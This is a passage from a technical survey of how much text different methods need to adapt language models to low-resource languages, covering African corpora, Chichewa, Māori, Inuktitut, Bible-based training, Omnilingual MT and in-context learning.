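The Japanese figures are also a poor guide to what either route can achieve in African languages. Yu and colleagues collected 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili, 500 million of Hausa and 350 million of Zulu. Sarashina's developers had an estimated 2.3 trillion tokens of Japanese. If knowledge of a place grows with the logarithm of the text in its language, doubling the Zulu collection would add only as much knowledge as doubling the Japanese one, but would take 350 million new tokens instead of about 2.3 trillion.

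## Languages with almost no text

Most African languages have far less text than the 350 million tokens of Zulu that Yu and colleagues collected. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (October 2026), a report from the Data Science for Social Impact laboratory at the University of Pretoria, counts the openly available African text that its team gathered from web crawls, Wikipedia and earlier collections. After removing duplicates and very short documents, the team had 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages, about half of them in Afrikaans and Swahili. 173 of the languages have under a million tokens each, and about 19 million in total. Of these, 86 have under ten thousand tokens each, roughly the length of a short story. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, so most are missing from the collection.

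Part of the shortage exists because web crawls miss or mislabel text that is already online. Common Crawl, the web archive that most developers start from, recognises only 28 African languages, and a Hausa page mislabelled as Arabic is left out of Hausa corpora. When 85 contributors submitted 700 web addresses in 34 languages, the next crawl contained 279% more Tswana pages and 160% more Luganda pages. But a language with 100,000 tokens would still have fewer than half a million if its text grew as much as Tswana's.

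### Sorting languages by their text

*BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), a January 2026 paper from Microsoft, chooses a method for each language based on how many words of that language are in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text in more than a thousand languages.

| Words in FineWeb2 | Method |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 million | Translate the user's question into English, let an existing model answer, translate the answer back |
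| 5 million to 2 billion | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning on instructions |
| More than 2 billion | Fine-tuning only, because existing models already cover the language |

The researchers call these boundaries indicative, and they didn't test the lowest one. The smallest language they adapted was Chichewa, spoken in Malawi, for which they had about 144 million tokens of rewritten web text. The paper doesn't show that continued pretraining would work with 6 million words.

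### Chichewa and Māori

The team adapted Google's Gemma 3 models to Chichewa and Māori separately. Each run made four passes over the equal mixture of rewritten web text, English and translated English. The table gives scores before and after this training. Translation scores are BLEU, and the rest are percentages.

| Test | Chichewa, 1B | Chichewa, 4B | Chichewa, 12B | Māori, 4B | Māori, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
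| Translation from English | 0.4 → 9.5 | 2.2 → 12.8 | 9.7 → 13.8 | 2.6 → 24.4 | 10.6 → 25.1 |
| Translation into English | 5.0 → 14.8 | 17.3 → 23.9 | 25.6 → 27.8 | 14.4 → 25.9 | 23.3 → 30.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 28.1 → 26.0 | 38.2 → 45.4 | 59.6 → 61.0 | 34.4 → 47.8 | 59.1 → 63.6 |
| Exam knowledge | 26.8 → 23.0 | 50.8 → 55.3 | 60.8 → 64.5 | 39.0 → 45.5 | 45.0 → 49.0 |
| Easy science questions | 29.0 → 36.7 | 30.2 → 48.5 | 40.0 → 51.1 | 26.5 → 43.7 | 29.5 → 41.2 |
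| School mathematics | 2.0 → 3.2 | 17.2 → 31.6 | 44.0 → 53.2 | 14.0 → 24.0 | 58.4 → 52.0 |

The smallest Chichewa model learned to translate a little, but its reading and exam scores stayed at about 25%, the score expected from guessing. It was trained on the same Chichewa text as the larger models but started with much less ability. Its results therefore fit the African experiments, where final reasoning scores depended mostly on the base model.

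The science and mathematics gains may be inflated. Professionals translated the first four tests in the table. Microsoft's Azure Translator translated the last two, most of the other tests in the paper's average, and a third of the training text. A model trained on that translator's phrasing may score higher on tests that share it. The 4-billion-weight Chichewa model gained 7 and 5 points on the professionally translated reading and exam tests, and 18 and 14 points on the two machine-translated tests. The tests also differ in format and difficulty, so the translator may explain only some of this gap.

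Most of the gain came from unedited Chichewa web text, which alone raised the 4-billion-weight model's average on the Chichewa tests from 40.0 to 48.8. Rewriting that text raised the average to 49.4, adding English raised it to 49.6, and adding the translated English raised it to 51.8. When the training mixture contained no English, the model's score on the English tests fell only from 65.2 to 64.6. Llama 3.1 also lost little of its English when trained without English text in the Basque experiments.

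Fine-tuning on instructions afterwards did more damage. The Chichewa chat model got worse in many other languages, and its score on ToxiGen, an English toxicity benchmark where higher is better, fell from 81.5 to 42.5. The team repaired most of this without more training, by adding two sets of weight changes to the base model:

merged = base + 0.4 × (Google's chat model − base) + 0.6 × (Chichewa model − base)

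The merged model scored 77.6 on ToxiGen and kept most of its gains in Chichewa.

### Inuktitut: translating the question

Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, falls below the 5-million-word boundary. *BYOL* trained two small translation models from scratch, one from Inuktitut into English and one from English into Inuktitut. Most of the training text was 1.3 million sentence pairs from the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature. Averaged over four test sets, the models scored 32.8 BLEU into English and 16.3 into Inuktitut. Azure Translator scored 29.2 and 11.9, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 14.8 and 5.6 with five examples in the prompt.

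The team then gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 multiple-choice exam questions in Inuktitut. Translating the questions into English first raised accuracy by 14.6%, 14.4% and 11.5%, though the models still did better on the original English questions. Because the answers were only option letters, the test never used the model that writes Inuktitut, which is the weaker of the two. A person asking for advice in Inuktitut would depend on that model.

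Inuktitut is also unusual in having far more translated text than most languages with so little web text, because its government publishes in two languages. Its 1.3 million pairs would make it a medium-resource language under the classification in *Omnilingual MT*, which counts paired text instead of web text.

### Learning from the Bible

For many small languages, the largest translated text is the Bible. Ebrahimi and Kann (2021), in *How to Adapt Your Pretrained Multilingual Model to 1600 Languages*, studied what a model can learn from the New Testament alone, which has about 8,000 verses, or about 400,000 tokens per language. They adapted XLM-R, an older multilingual model that fills in missing words but cannot write text, to 30 languages it had not been trained on. The adapted models then learned two labelling tasks from English examples only.

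Continued pretraining raised accuracy in labelling parts of speech from 36.9% to 54.6%, averaged over ten languages. The score for finding names rose from 43.0 to 47.3 over 22 languages, and to 49.3 when training included verses paired with their English translations. Adding up to 30,000 new tokens with random starting values gave worse results than keeping the old vocabulary. No version learned anything useful about Coptic, whose script XLM-R's tokenizer could not represent. The new tokens could represent the script, but 400,000 tokens of text were apparently too few to learn the language and its script together.

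The Bible's narrow subject matter also limited the gains. When Ebrahimi and Kann replaced the Bible with the same amount of Wikipedia text for three languages written in Cyrillic, the average score for names after continued pretraining was 45.4 instead of 38.9. The comparison favors Wikipedia because the test sentences also came from Wikipedia. Teaching the task with Russian examples instead of English ones helped more, raising the score from 30.7 to 49.7 without any training on the three languages.

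### Omnilingual MT

*Omnilingual MT*, a March 2026 paper from Meta, extends this approach to models that generate text. Most of its 1,600 languages have little paired text besides the Bible. Of the 1,561 language varieties in its Bible test, 1,289 have between 1,000 and 40,000 translated documents, most of which are single sentences.

The main system starts from Llama 3.1 8B. The team doubled the vocabulary to 256,000 tokens, which cut the average test sentence from 80.7 tokens to 44.8. They first trained only the embeddings and the output layer, at four times the learning rate of the main run, so that the new tokens had usable embeddings before the other weights changed. They then trained all the weights for up to 50,000 steps on data that included up to 50,000 web documents per language, Bible translations, dictionaries and back-translated sentences. No run used monolingual text alone,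 so the results can't show how much the paired text added.

In a trial with a 1-billion-weight model, the larger vocabulary improved translation at every resource level. Most earlier experiments with new tokens had worse results, perhaps because this trial added an average of fewer than a hundred tokens per language (128,000 across 1,500 languages).

In another trial, the rarest languages' scores for translation into English peaked when back-translated text made up 20% of the training text and fell when its share rose to 75%. Scores for better-documented languages kept rising, probably because the model could already produce better translations for them.

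The next table shows scores on BOUQuET, a test set that covers 275 languages. The scores are in chrF++, a version of the character measure used for Tibetan, and range from 0 to 100. Gemma 3 is the 27-billion-weight version.

| Translated documents per language | Into English: Llama 3 8B | Omnilingual MT 8B | Gemma 3 | From English: Llama 3 8B | Omnilingual MT 8B | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
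| Over 50 million | 61.0 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 52.7 | 60.7 | 62.6 |
| 1 to 50 million | 39.8 | 53.5 | 51.3 | 26.0 | 45.8 | 40.9 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 27.5 | 38.7 | 34.8 | 13.1 | 30.8 | 24.0 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 21.6 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 9.5 | 18.8 | 14.8 |
| Under 1,000 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 24.6 | 8.2 | 12.6 | 11.6 |

For languages with 1,000 to 40,000 translated documents, the training doubled Llama's score for writing the language and raised its score for understanding it by six points. Gemma 3, a much larger model without this training, understood these languages about as well but wrote them worse. For languages with fewer than 1,000 documents, the training barely improved understanding. A model may score near 20 on translation into English without understanding the language at all, since any two English sentences share some short character sequences.

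On the Bible test, the team estimated how human judges would rate each translation into English on a five-point scale. The 8-billion-weight system passed 2.5, roughly meaning that most sentences keep their core meaning, for 440 languages, compared with 221 for Meta's earlier NLLB system. Both systems reached 3.5 for only about 130. Passing 2.5 in 440 of 1,560 languages does not support the paper's description of its models as close to solving the understanding half of translation. The count may also be lower for other kinds of text, because the test is the Gospel of John, the models trained on the other books of the Bible, and about 30% of John's verses closely resemble verses in those books.

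Omnilingual MT did better than chance when translating into about 1,200 languages, while other systems did so for 300 or 400. The team acknowledges that its automatic measures can't judge grammar or fluency in rare languages, so these figures show only in how many languages the output resembled the correct text at all.

Human judges rated a smaller sample. For 18 directions from a well-documented language into a poorly documented one, the average rating was 2.99, compared with 1.61 for the best competing system. For the 15 opposite directions, it was 3.26, compared with 2.69. The improvement was larger for translation into the poorly documented language, where the other systems were weaker. The system still handled some languages poorly, and most translations from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language, received the lowest rating.

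### Teaching through the prompt

In-context learning can make use of a few translated sentences without training on them. In one experiment, *Omnilingual MT* searched its paired text for sentences similar to the one being translated and put them in the prompt with their translations. On 20 of the hardest languages, this raised the adapted model's score for translation into English from 29.9 to 36.2, while fine-tuning on the same pairs lowered it slightly, to 29.0. For translation from English, fine-tuning raised the score from 24.1 to 28.9, and the examples raised it only to 26.8. The original Llama also improved with examples in the prompt, but only to 22.9 into English and 17.5 from English, so prompting did not replace the continued pretraining.

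In *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on 20 languages, using three chat models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The main task was sorting sentences into seven topics, where always choosing the most common topic scores 25%. Five of the languages, including Santali, N'Ko and Dzongkha, use scripts that are rare on the web.

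Fine-tuning worked well for most languages in familiar scripts but failed for some of the others. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, whose tokenizer splits Santali into almost one token per byte, scored slightly below 25% in Santali after fine-tuning. Putting one similar Santali sentence and its English translation in the prompt, without a topic label, worked much better. The same method raised accuracy by more than 22 points on average across the languages where a model had started below 30%.

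The models may have learned very little of the language from this. The program picked the example that shared words with the test sentence, so the two probably often had the same topic. The model could then answer from the example's English translation alone. Examples picked at random often lowered accuracy, which is consistent with the model relying on the shared topic.

Word lists that gave a translation for each word always helped two of the models identify topics, but the third, Llama 3.2, got worse in some languages when the list was poor. The gains reached about 60 points for three languages, including Santali and N'Ko, but the researchers had built those lists by aligning the test collection with its own English version. They excluded them from the main comparison because the lists could reveal the correct translation. Word lists did not help with reading comprehension.

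A grammar book combines explanations with translated examples. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested the two separately for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples. Fine-tuning an ordinary translation model on them worked about as well as giving a language model the whole book. Grammatical information was more useful for judging whether a sentence was grammatical and for labelling the parts of words than for translation.

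### How much text each method has needed

Even a small amount of commissioned translation can help. For *Omnilingual MT*, linguists wrote about 2,200 sentences covering a wide range of grammar, and translators translated them into 109 languages. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on these sentences in five African languages raised its average score from 8.5 to 22.3 for translation into those languages, and from 14.5 to 23.2 for translation into English. The translations were still poor. NLLB, which already covered the five languages, scored 31.8 and 39.4 without the new sentences.

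The table lists the smallest amounts of text that have produced a clear gain with these methods. No team kept reducing the text until the gain disappeared, so smaller amounts might be enough.

| Method | Text in the language | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Translated examples in the prompt | One similar sentence per question, from a small translated collection | Sorting texts by topic |
| Fine-tuning on commissioned translations | About 2,200 sentences | Rough translation in both directions |
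| Continued pretraining of XLM-R | About 400,000 tokens | Labelling parts of speech and names |
| Continued pretraining on 1,600 languages | 1,000 to 40,000 translated documents, mostly single sentences, plus any web text | Translation, more from English than into it |
| Continued pretraining on one language and English | About 144 million tokens | Translation, and exam and reading scores in models with at least 4 billion weights |
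| A separate translation system | 1.3 million sentence pairs | An existing model's answers to translated questions |

The best evidence for amounts between 400,000 and 144 million tokens comes from Yu and colleagues' experiments with African languages, in which 11 million tokens of Twi, as part of a mixture of many languages, improved the model's Twi considerably. Of the 256 languages in the Pretoria collection, 173 have less than a tenth as much text. For the 86 languages with under ten thousand tokens, the 2,200 commissioned sentences, about 34,000 words in English, would provide several times as much text as the Pretoria team found.
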